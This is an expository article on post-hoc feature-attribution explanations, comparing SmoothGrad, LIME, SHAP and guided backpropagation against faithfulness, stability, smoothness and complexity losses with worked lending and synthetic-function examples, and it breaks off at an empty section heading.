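# Optimising post-hoc explanations directly for faithfulness, stability and simplicity

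## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what properties should it have?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. It is produced after the model is trained, without changing the model. People want one when the model is too complicated to understand by reading it directly, as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees usually are. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table) a number for its contribution to the output. A bank might use feature attributions to tell an applicant which entries on a form lowered their credit score.

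Dozens of methods produce feature attributions, and they often disagree. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have no known correct explanation to check against, so they judge explanations by their properties. Four properties matter most here. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Stability is how little the explanation changes between similar inputs. Smoothness is how similar the scores of related features are within one explanation. Complexity is how much a reader has to take in.

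Popular methods are designed to produce explanations with these properties through their procedures. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) introduces a newer method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE). POE defines a loss for each property, which is lower when the explanation has more of that property, and searches for the scores that minimise a weighted sum of the losses.

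### A model, its gradient and its attributions

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns one number, $f(x)$. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the score for one class. The model is a black box when the person explaining it can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the computation in between.

Take a lending model with two features, income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$, both in tens of thousands:

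$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + 3\max(0,\ x_1 - 2).$$

Each unit of savings adds one point to the credit score, and each unit of income above 2 adds three points. Applicant A has an income of 1 and savings of 2, and scores 2 points. Applicant B has an income of 3 and the same savings, and scores 5. Real models have far more features, but many neural networks also consist of linear pieces joined at bends like the one at an income of 2.

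The gradient, written $\nabla f(x)$, lists how fast the output changes as each feature increases slightly while the others stay fixed. For A it is $(0, 1)$, where the entry for income is zero because a small raise would leave A below the threshold. For B it is $(3, 1)$. An attribution vector $w$ is any list with one score per feature, and the gradient is the simplest candidate. But the gradient describes only tiny changes, so A's zero for income is misleading for a large raise.

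### How SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP work

SmoothGrad averages gradients. It comes from image classification, where a picture of the gradient tends to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered apparently at random. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate sharply at very small scales. They followed the derivatives for one pixel along a short path between two images that look identical to a human. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives changed significantly. Their remedy is to make $n$ copies of the input, add random Gaussian noise to each, and average the gradients at the noisy copies:

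$$w_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the pictures beyond 50 copies, and got the best balance with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. In the lending example, with $\sigma = 1$ and many copies, about 16% of A's noisy copies land above the income threshold. A's income score therefore rises from 0 to 0.48, while B's falls from 3 to 2.52. This brings the two explanations closer together, which is why Tadesse and colleagues treat SmoothGrad as a method for stability. Smilkov and colleagues originally wanted only cleaner pictures, which they judged by eye. Sarpong and Commey show that, with enough copies, SmoothGrad's average equals the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the average of $f$ over the neighbourhood.

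LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the complicated one near the input of interest. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set two main requirements for an explanation: a person must be able to understand it, and it must match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the input. LIME generates altered versions $z$ of the input, queries the model on each, and fits a simple function $g$, usually linear, to the answers:

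$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, so close neighbours count most. The list $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$ in ones and zeros, recording for example which words of a text are present. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, and in the LIME experiments on text and images it rules out any explanation with more than $K$ non-zero weights. LIME therefore aims for faithfulness through the squared term and low complexity through the limit $K$. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so LIME first selects $K$ of them with the lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the weights by least squares. In the LIME paper's opening example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence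 of fatigue as evidence against it. In their comparisons, Tadesse and colleagues use a simplified LIME that fits $w \cdot \tilde{x}$ to $f(\tilde{x})$ at random points $\tilde{x}$ near the input, with no distance weights and no complexity term.

The weight LIME gives income depends on how widely it samples around applicant A. If all the sampled neighbours have incomes below 2, a fitted line with a free intercept gives income a weight of 0. If there are neighbours on both sides of the threshold, the line is fitted across the bend and the weight is between 0 and 3.

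SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its players. Imagine the players joining in a random order. Each receives the average amount by which the winnings rise when that player joins. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

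$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The sum has a term for every subset of the other features, so calculating it exactly quickly becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. Software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

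Suppose zero stands in for any unknown feature in the lending model. For applicant B, income adds 3 points and savings add 2, in either order, and the scores sum to B's 5 points. When features interact, what each one adds depends on the order and on the stand-in values. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With stand-in values of $(0, 0)$, neither feature has any effect without the other, so each gets a Shapley score of one half. With stand-in values of $(1, 0)$, $x_2$ gets a score of 1 and $x_1$ gets 0, because only $x_2$ differs from its stand-in value.

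SHAP is meant to be faithful in the sense of meeting three conditions. Local accuracy requires the scores, plus a baseline, to sum to the model's output. Missingness requires features absent from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three conditions once the meaning of an absent feature is fixed.

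A SHAP score is an amount of output, whereas a gradient is a slope, so they have different units. In a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, the SHAP score is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its average. B's savings have a gradient of 1 point per unit and a SHAP score of 2 points. Both are correct, but a loss that compares scores with slopes will penalise the SHAP score unless someone converts it to a slope first.

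### The properties as losses

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the formulas that researchers use for properties of explanations. They found different names for the same quantity and different quantities under the same name. Researchers may call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. The choice of formula matters because different uses require different properties. In their example, a loan applicant needs a short list of changes to make, every one of which must affect the decision. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions may accept a long list with some false leads, as long as nothing important is missing.

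Where Tadesse and colleagues define a loss, the definition below follows theirs. Each loss applies to a fixed set of inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$ with explanations $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(N)}$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary length of a vector. The worked examples evaluate the gradient explanations of the two applicants, $(0, 1)$ for A and $(3, 1)$ for B.

**Faithfulness.** Gradient matching measures the squared distance between the explanation and the model's gradient:

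$$\sum_n \bigl\|w^{(n)} - \nabla f(x^{(n)})\bigr\|^2.$$

For the gradient explanation this is 0 by construction. Function matching instead uses the scores as linear weights and checks whether they reproduce the model's output:

$$\sum_n \bigl(w^{(n)} \cdot x^{(n)} - f(x^{(n)})\bigr)^2.$$

For A, the weights give $0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 2$, which is A's score. For B, they give $3 \cdot 3 + 1 \cdot 2 = 11$, but the true score is 5, so the loss is 36. The same explanation is perfectly faithful by one formula and badly unfaithful by the other.

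Infidelity concerns changes in the output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, choose a random perturbation $I$ to subtract from the input and define infidelity as the expected squared gap between the output change that the explanation predicts and the change that actually occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I \cdot w - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

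Suppose the perturbation sets either income or savings to zero, with equal probability. For B, the gradient explanation predicts a drop of 9 points when income is set to zero, but the true drop is 3. It correctly predicts the effect of setting savings to zero. B's infidelity is therefore $(36 + 0)/2 = 18$, and A's is 0. If the perturbations were small enough to keep B on the same side of the threshold, B's infidelity would also be 0. Because the score depends on the perturbations, anyone who reports it has to report them too.

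Another group of measures tests only whether the explanation picks out the right features. Subhash and colleagues describe two of these measures. Comprehensiveness resets the top-ranked features to a baseline and measures how much the output changes. Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked features and measures how much of the output is lost. B's top feature is income. Resetting income to zero changes the score by 3 points, and keeping only income loses 2 points.

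**Stability.** The average-difference loss compares every pair of explanations, weighted by the similarity $S_{nm}$ of the two inputs:

$$\sum_{n,m} \bigl\|w^{(n)} - w^{(m)}\bigr\|^2\, S_{nm}.$$

The explanations of A and B differ by 3 in the income score. With a similarity of 1, and each pair counted in both orders, the loss is $9 + 9 = 18$. The maximum-difference loss keeps only the worst comparison for each input:

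$$\sum_n \max_m \bigl\|w^{(n)} - w^{(m)}\bigr\|^2.$$

With two inputs, this is also 18. If we add a third applicant whose explanation equals A's, the average-difference loss becomes 36 and the maximum-difference loss becomes 27.

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced alongside infidelity, does not use a fixed set of inputs. It searches all inputs $y$ within a radius $r$ of $x$ for the largest change in the explanation:

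$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \bigl\|w(y) - w(x)\bigr\|.$$

For applicant A, the gradient's max-sensitivity is 0 up to a radius of $r = 1$, because no neighbour has an income above the threshold, and it jumps to 3 just beyond that. The collection by Subhash and colleagues includes two related measures. Average-sensitivity takes the mean change over the neighbourhood. At a radius of 1.5 it is only about 0.33 for A, since few neighbours are over the threshold. Local stability divides the change by the distance between the two inputs. It is 3 for A but 30 for an applicant with an income of 1.9, just short of the threshold, while max-sensitivity at the same radius is still 3. Local stability is more useful for ruling out sudden jumps, and average-sensitivity for assessing the typical case.

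**Smoothness.** This loss compares features within a single explanation, weighted by how closely related the features are:

$$\sum_n \sum_{i,j} \bigl|w^{(n)}_i - w^{(n)}_j\bigr|^2\, \tilde{S}_{ij}.$$

In an image, $\tilde{S}_{ij}$ would be high for neighbouring pixels. Here, income and savings are treated as related, with a weight of 1. A's scores differ by 1 and B's by 2, so squaring the differences and counting both orders gives $2 + 8 = 10$. Smoothness is easy to confuse with stability, partly because SmoothGrad, despite its name, averages over nearby inputs rather than neighbouring features.

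**Complexity.** The loss is the sum of the absolute scores:

$$\sum_n \sum_i \bigl|w^{(n)}_i\bigr|.$$

That comes to $1 + 4 = 5$. Counting the non-zero scores, as LIME's limit $K$ does, is closer to what a reader experiences, but Tadesse and colleagues prefer the sum because it is easier to minimise. The two measures can rank explanations differently, since a hundred tiny scores may have a smaller sum than a single large one.

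The table compares the gradient explanation with two others. One gives both applicants the average of their gradients, $(1.5, 1)$, and the other gives every feature a score of zero. To calculate max-sensitivity, we assume that each of these two explanations stays the same for all inputs.

| Loss | Gradient | Shared average | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 0 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Function matching | 36 | 4.5 | 29 |
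| Infidelity, one feature removed (A plus B) | 18 | 2.25 | 8.5 |
| Average difference | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum difference | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-sensitivity, radius 1.5 (for each applicant) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothness | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Complexity | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The all-zero explanation has the best possible stability, smoothness and complexity, but gives the applicants no information. Yeh and colleagues make the same point about sensitivity, which is zero for any constant explanation. Stability is only useful when an explanation also has some faithfulness. In the table, which explanation is best also depends on the faithfulness measure used.

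### Encouraging a property and optimising for it

In SmoothGrad, averaging over noisy copies of the input tends to bring neighbouring explanations closer together, and a larger $\sigma$ means more averaging, but no step measures the stability of the result. Tadesse and colleagues say that designers of most attribution methods likewise choose a computation that should encourage the desired property, run it and accept the output. Such methods can produce explanations that lack the property.

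Direct optimisation starts from the other end. The scores are the unknowns, and the user states what would make them good:

$$\min_{w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(N)}}\ \sum_k \lambda_k\, L_k\bigl(w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(N)}\bigr).$$

Each $L_k$ is the loss for one property, and its trade-off weight $\lambda_k$ sets how much that property counts. In the lending example, weights of 2/3 on gradient matching and 1/3 on average difference give $(1, 1)$ for A and $(2, 1)$ for B, and each loss equals 2.

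The approaches overlap somewhat. LIME also minimises a loss, and its complexity term means that it optimises for simplicity as well as faithfulness. But it explains each input separately, and its objective has no term for the explanations of other inputs, so it cannot trade faithfulness against stability.

When two losses conflict, no single explanation is best, but some are still clearly worse than others. For example, the scores $(0, 1)$ for A and $(2, 1)$ for B have a gradient-matching loss of 1 and an average-difference loss of 8. Changing them to $(0.5, 1)$ and $(2.5, 1)$ halves the gradient-matching loss and leaves the average-difference loss at 8, so the new pair is better. The Pareto front is the set of explanations that can't be improved on one property without getting worse on another. For these two losses, the front runs from the gradient explanation, with a gradient-matching loss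 of 0 and an average-difference loss of 18, to the shared average, with losses of 4.5 and 0. The all-zero explanation is not on the front because the shared average is equally stable and closer to the gradients. If complexity is added as a third property, the all-zero explanation joins the front because no other explanation has a complexity of zero.

With applicants A and B as given, SmoothGrad happens to be on the front because their incomes are equally far from the threshold. If B's income rises from 3 to 4, the gradients stay the same, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ gives income scores of 0.48 and 2.93, for a gradient-matching loss of 0.23. Scores of 0.27 and 2.73 are just as far apart, and therefore just as stable, with a loss of 0.15. Direct optimisation would find these scores, but SmoothGrad cannot, however many noisy copies it uses.

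The front also depends on the formula used to define each property. If B's income is 3 again and faithfulness is measured by function matching, giving both applicants the scores $(1.5, 0.25)$ reproduces both outputs exactly: $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$ for A and $4.5 + 0.5 = 5$ for B. These scores are also perfectly stable, so faithfulness and stability no longer conflict, and the gradient explanation is no longer on the front. But the scores value savings at 0.25 points per unit, while the model awards a full point.

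## Do common explanation methods achieve the properties they target?

Whether common explanation methods achieve the properties they target depends on the model. SmoothGrad usually stabilises the explanations of image networks, as intended, but on some simple functions its noise leaves stability unchanged or reduces it. LIME and SHAP, which aim for faithfulness, can give quite different explanations for nearly identical inputs. In the workshop abstract *Optimizing Machine Learning Explanations for Properties*, Tadesse, Yacoby and colleagues reported that SmoothGrad and LIME do not consistently achieve the properties they encourage. The later paper on POE tested this on functions simple enough to check by hand.

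### SmoothGrad on three functions

Take a function of one feature, and suppose SmoothGrad uses so many noisy copies that sampling error disappears. Its score is then the average of $f'(x + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\delta$. (This is the $\sigma$ of the SmoothGrad formula. Tadesse and colleagues write it as $\delta$.)

For $f(x) = x^3$ the gradient is $3x^2$. The noise averages to 0 and its square averages to $\delta^2$, so

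$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[3(x + \varepsilon)^2\bigr] = 3x^2 + 3\delta^2.$$

Every score rises by the same amount, so the difference between the scores of any two inputs doesn't change. The noise therefore doesn't improve stability, but it raises the gradient-matching loss from 0 to $9\delta^4$ per input.

For $f(x) = \sin x$ the gradient is $\cos x$, and $\cos(x + \varepsilon) = \cos x \cos\varepsilon - \sin x \sin\varepsilon$. The average of $\sin\varepsilon$ is 0 by symmetry and the average of $\cos\varepsilon$ is $e^{-\delta^2/2}$, which gives

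$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(x + \varepsilon)\bigr] = e^{-\delta^2/2}\cos x.$$

All scores and the differences between them shrink by the same factor. Stability improves but faithfulness declines, which is the trade-off SmoothGrad's users expect.

For $f(x) = e^x$ the gradient is $e^x$ too, and the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ is $e^{\delta^2/2}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{x + \varepsilon}\bigr] = e^{\delta^2/2}\,e^x.$$

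Now the scores grow, and the differences grow with them. Both properties get worse.

The table gives the numbers for two inputs, $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, with $\delta = 1$. The average-difference loss again uses a similarity of 1.

| Function | Gradients | SmoothGrad scores | Gradient matching, SmoothGrad | Average difference, gradient | Average difference, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | 0 and 3 | 3 and 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
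| $\sin x$ | 1 and 0.54 | 0.61 and 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| $e^x$ | 1 and 2.72 | 1.65 and 4.48 | 3.53 | 5.90 | 16.05 |

On the cubic, SmoothGrad has a gradient-matching loss of 18 and doesn't bring the two inputs' scores any closer together. Giving both inputs a score of 1.5 would remove the difference with a loss of only 4.5. On the sine, SmoothGrad does bring the scores closer together, but its loss is much higher than necessary. Scores of 0.91 and 0.63 are as close together as SmoothGrad's, and their loss is 0.016 instead of 0.20.

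A Taylor expansion shows what separates the three cases. SmoothGrad's score is

$$f'(x) + \tfrac{\delta^2}{2} f'''(x) + \dots,$$

so to a first approximation the noise adds a multiple of the third derivative. For the cubic this is a constant. For the sine it has the opposite sign to the gradient and pulls the scores towards zero, and for the exponential it has the same sign and pushes them away. For a quadratic function the third derivative is zero, and SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient at every noise level.

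These results are compatible with two published proofs that SmoothGrad is stable, because both proofs assume limits on the model that only some of these functions meet. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the model's output is at most $F$ in absolute value, and proves that the explanation then changes by at most $2F/\delta^2$ per unit of distance between inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes a largest gradient, and its bound is proportional to that gradient divided by $\delta$. The sine meets both conditions, but the cubic and the exponential meet neither because their outputs and gradients grow without limit.

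Trained networks are better placed because a classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones alone) has finitely many linear pieces and therefore a largest gradient. Enough noise must eventually stabilise the explanations of such a model, but the practical difficulty is knowing how much is enough. Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, computed guarantees for a rescaled SmoothGrad at the noise settings its inventors suggest, and found that these guarantees ruled out no amount of change.

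SmoothGrad's effect on stability for all three functions also changes if the user rescales the scores, as software often does before drawing a heat map. If a model's output is the sum of the sines of its features, SmoothGrad multiplies every feature's score by the same factor. Dividing by the largest score then gives the same explanation as the plain gradient, which removes the gain in stability. For a sum of exponentials, rescaling removes the harm in the same way. For a sum of cubes, SmoothGrad improves the stability of the rescaled scores. At the inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, the rescaled gradients are $(0.25, 1)$ and $(1, 0.25)$, while SmoothGrad with $\delta = 1$ gives $(0.4, 1)$ and $(1, 0.4)$, which are closer together.

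### The tests on synthetic functions

Tadesse and colleagues ran SmoothGrad and LIME on functions of three, five and seven features. Most were sums of one-feature functions: cubes, exponentials, sines, $\sin(e^x)$, and sines added to a linear or quadratic trend. The inputs were a regular grid from −5 to 5 in each feature for the three-feature functions, and random points in the same range for the others. The noise level ranged from 0.00001 to 3. For each setting, the researchers calculated the explanations' faithfulness and stability losses without rescaling them. The features in these sums do not interact, so the formulas above apply to each feature separately.

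On the cubic, SmoothGrad's stability loss did not depend on $\delta$, which follows from the algebra. Tadesse and colleagues note that earlier work on the benefits of noise measured stability as change per unit of distance, and they doubt that its conclusions carry over to their average-difference loss. But SmoothGrad's scores for the cubic differ from the gradients by a constant, so the noise also leaves local stability and max-sensitivity unchanged, and the choice of measure does not explain the result. The noise fails to improve stability because the function has no largest output or gradient.

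On the exponential, SmoothGrad followed a single trend as the noise level $\delta$ changed. By the formula, at $\delta = 3$ its scores are 90 times the gradient and its stability loss is about 8,100 times as large as without noise. Both losses are lowest with no noise. On the sine, the same noise shrinks the scores to about 1% of the gradient, so SmoothGrad comes close to the useless all-zero explanation.

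LIME's results followed a similar pattern to SmoothGrad's in these tests, which a theorem by Agarwal and colleagues explains. The theorem covers a version of LIME that draws Gaussian samples around the input and fits a linear model with an intercept, without distance weights or a limit on the number of features. With enough samples, the linear model's weights equal SmoothGrad's scores for any function. Both are the covariance between the feature and the output over the sampled points, divided by the variance of the noise. The three formulas therefore also apply to this version of LIME.

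The LIME in the tests by Tadesse and colleagues differs in one respect that matters a good deal at small $\delta$. The formula they give has no intercept, so the fitted function must be zero when all features are zero. For a small $\delta$, the average squared error of weights $w$ is roughly

$$\bigl(f(x) - w \cdot x\bigr)^2 + \delta^2\,\bigl\|\nabla f(x) - w\bigr\|^2.$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, the first term comes to dominate. Among all the weights that reproduce the output exactly, LIME then picks the ones nearest to the gradient:

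$$w \;\to\; \nabla f(x) + \frac{f(x) - \nabla f(x) \cdot x}{\|x\|^2}\,x.$$

An intercept would absorb the first term and let the weights approach the gradient. Tadesse and colleagues state that LIME approaches the gradient as $\delta$ goes to zero, but without an intercept this holds only where $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$.

Applicant B in the lending example has an income of 3, savings of 2 and a score of 5, with a gradient of $(3, 1)$. LIME without an intercept would give weights of about $(1.62, 0.08)$. These reproduce the score, but the weight on savings is 0.08 points per unit, while the model's score rises by a full point per unit. The weights also become erratic when inputs are close to zero. For $e^x$ at inputs of 0.1 and −0.1, the weights are 11.05 and −9.05, although the gradients are 1.11 and 0.90. A test of this formula at small $\delta$ would make LIME look perfect on function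 matching and poor on gradient matching, and much of its instability would come from the missing intercept. However, LIME was reported to be faithful by gradient matching for the cubic, which fits a regression with an intercept better, so the code may have included an intercept that the formula leaves out.

The tested LIME also drops the distance weights and the sparsity limit. Dropping the weights probably matters little, since Gaussian samples already cluster around the input, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Dropping the sparsity limit matters more, because Tadesse and colleagues also compare the methods on complexity. They find that LIME offers no way to trade complexity against faithfulness, but the original LIME does, through its sparsity limit $K$.

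Another limitation is that the stability loss in the revised version of the paper sets the similarity to 1 for every pair of inputs. It therefore penalises a difference between the explanations at −5 and 5 as heavily as one between neighbours, although people who want stable explanations usually care about neighbours. This doesn't undermine the results for the cubic and the exponential, because noise leaves every difference unchanged for the cubic and multiplies them all by the same factor for the exponential, whatever the weights. It matters more for functions such as $\sin(e^x)$, where noise affects slow and rapid oscillations differently.

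SHAP has no noise level to vary, so it contributes a single point to the comparison. The first version of the paper called SHAP's losses "unreasonable" next to those of the other methods. The difference in units between SHAP scores and gradients is enough to produce such losses, so they are not evidence that SHAP misses its own target. For a sum of cubes with inputs centred on zero, the SHAP score of a feature is $x^3$ and the gradient is $3x^2$. At $x = -2$, the SHAP score is −8 because the feature lowers the output compared with its average, and the gradient is 12 because increasing the feature would raise the output. Both are correct, but their squared difference is 400.

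The synthetic tests show that a user cannot count on $\delta$ to control stability, because its effect depends on the function. They provide little evidence of how often this problem occurs in practice. Tadesse and colleagues also trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, where SmoothGrad and LIME again had higher losses than POE, but most of the evidence on trained models comes from other researchers.

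### Unstable explanations of trained models

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched for the worst-case neighbour of each test input, meaning the point at most 0.1 away in any feature that maximised the change in the explanation divided by the distance between the inputs. They applied this to LIME and SHAP explanations of random forests on standard tabular datasets, and to seven methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbours for a small neural network. On the digits, every method's explanations varied between neighbours. LIME's varied most, because it scores whole patches of the image and a patch can switch from important to unimportant. The search allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which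 are slow, so their true worst cases may be worse than those found.

Part of LIME's instability is sampling noise. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that LIME draws a new set of neighbours at every call, so explaining the same input twice gives two different explanations. A stability measure that divides the difference between explanations by the distance between inputs magnifies this noise. If two runs differ by 0.01 through chance alone, inputs 0.001 apart will show a ratio of about 10. Drawing more samples reduces the noise but takes more computation. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples LIME needs grows slightly faster than the number of features, while the number SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Their experiments needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad again stabilised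 sooner than LIME.

Plain gradients are also unstable, even though they involve no sampling, so sampling can't fully explain the instability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the example of a photograph of a bull mastiff and an altered copy that looks almost identical to a person. The network recognised the breed in both, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient maps were very different.

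Whether this is a failure depends on what the network is doing. If the network relies on background noise in one image but not in the other, a faithful explanation should change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept such changes when the purpose is to debug the model, but object when it is to understand the phenomenon the model predicts, because the reader then needs to know which aspects the model uses consistently.

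Greater stability also did not mean greater faithfulness in a comparison on simpler models. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose formulas supply reference explanations. SHAP was the most stable method by change per unit of distance. LIME was the most accurate but appeared to be the least stable overall.

An attacker can exploit an explanation's instability. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou devised attacks that search for a small change to an image that alters the explanation but not the predicted class. Wang and colleagues used one of these attacks and a later variant to test whether smoothing helps, on 500 images from each of two smaller datasets and 1,000 from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. SmoothGrad's maps changed less than those of the plain gradient on most measures. They also changed less than those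 of Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line from a blank input to the real one. On ordinary image networks, then, SmoothGrad tends to achieve the stability it targets, even under attack.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked LIME and SHAP by changing the model being explained. Both methods query the model at artificial inputs, which often look unlike real data. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects the difference and applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants but a harmless one to the artificial inputs. LIME and SHAP would then describe the harmless rule. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* treats this as a case of instability, but it is more exactly a failure of faithfulness, because the explanation describes the model's behaviour on inputs that match no real applicant. SmoothGrad also evaluates the model away from the real input, but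 only at noisy copies of it.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimal test of faithfulness. If an explanation describes what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Their parameter test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. Their data test compares maps from the original model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to a 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps by the rank correlation between pixels, structural similarity, and the correlation between histograms of the edges in each map.

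Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activations of a late layer to draw a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. For the remaining methods, the pictures and the pixel rankings gave conflicting results. Tadesse and colleagues cite this work as evidence that SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM can lack faithfulness, as do Agarwal and colleagues, but Grad-CAM passed both tests.

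Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at ReLU units that were inactive for the input. Guided backpropagation also discards any negative gradient that reaches a unit. Suppose a network has two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each equal to $\max(0, x)$, and its output is $3h_1 - 2h_2$. For a positive $x$, the gradient is $3 - 2 = 1$, but guided backpropagation drops the −2 and gives a score of 3. If the weight −2 becomes −20, the output falls by 17 for every unit of $x$, and the score is still 3. In image networks, discarding negative gradients produces a crisp outline of the objects in the picture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector, because its maps look much the same even after every layer is given random weights.

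*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that the maps from all those that leave the backpropagated gradients unmodified change when the model's weights are randomised. For Integrated Gradients on a large image network, randomising the last layer reduced the rank correlation between the new and original maps almost to zero.

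*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test itself. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label also has the clearest edges. Maps of a trained network and a random one may therefore look alike because of the picture, even if the method responds to the model. To separate the two effects, the study used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network used, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. It passed these modified tests, as did plain gradients.

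The two findings can be reconciled. Guided backpropagation can show which object a network relies on, which is enough to pass the two-object test. The scores within the object may still ignore much of what the weights do, as in the two-unit example. Passing a randomisation test rules out one gross failure but does not show that the individual scores are right.

### What low sensitivity is worth

Guided backpropagation does very well on stability. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) measured the stability of several methods on 500 ImageNet images as a baseline for their own technique, which combines explanations. They added uniform noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to the input and recorded how much each explanation changed, so lower numbers mean more stable explanations.

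| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.994 | 0.784 | 0.515 |
| AlexNet | 0.800 | 0.622 | 0.430 |
| ResNet18 | 0.964 | 0.779 | 0.483 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.022 | 0.858 | 0.832 |
| MLPMixer | 1.200 | 0.643 | not tested |

SmoothGrad is more stable than the plain gradient on every network, by 16% to 22% on the first four and by 46% on MLPMixer. Because Decker and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled each map so that its largest score was 1, the improvement can't come from shrinking all the scores together, the way it does with the sine. The noise changes the pattern of the map, so this is better evidence for SmoothGrad than a drop in the raw loss would be.

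The sensitivity of guided backpropagation on VGG16 is about half that of the plain gradient, and this result is harder to interpret. A little noise hardly changes the edges in a photograph, so an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, would also have low sensitivity. Sensitivity alone therefore can't show whether a stable explanation describes the model or just the image. A low score counts in a method's favour only if other evidence shows that the explanation depends on the model.

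There is some evidence of that kind for guided backpropagation beyond the two-object images. On ResNet18, Decker and colleagues found an infidelity of 3.21, against 3.50 for the plain gradient, when they replaced pixels with zeros. When they removed the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest, their measure of the network's confidence fell by 3.09 for guided backpropagation and 0.58 for the plain gradient. The method evidently finds pixels that matter to the network, but an outline of the main object would often do the same, because image classifiers usually get their information from that object. Guided backpropagation can give a stable and useful answer about which parts of an image a network uses, but it can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, since it discards the negative gradients that would show this.

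### The part played by the model

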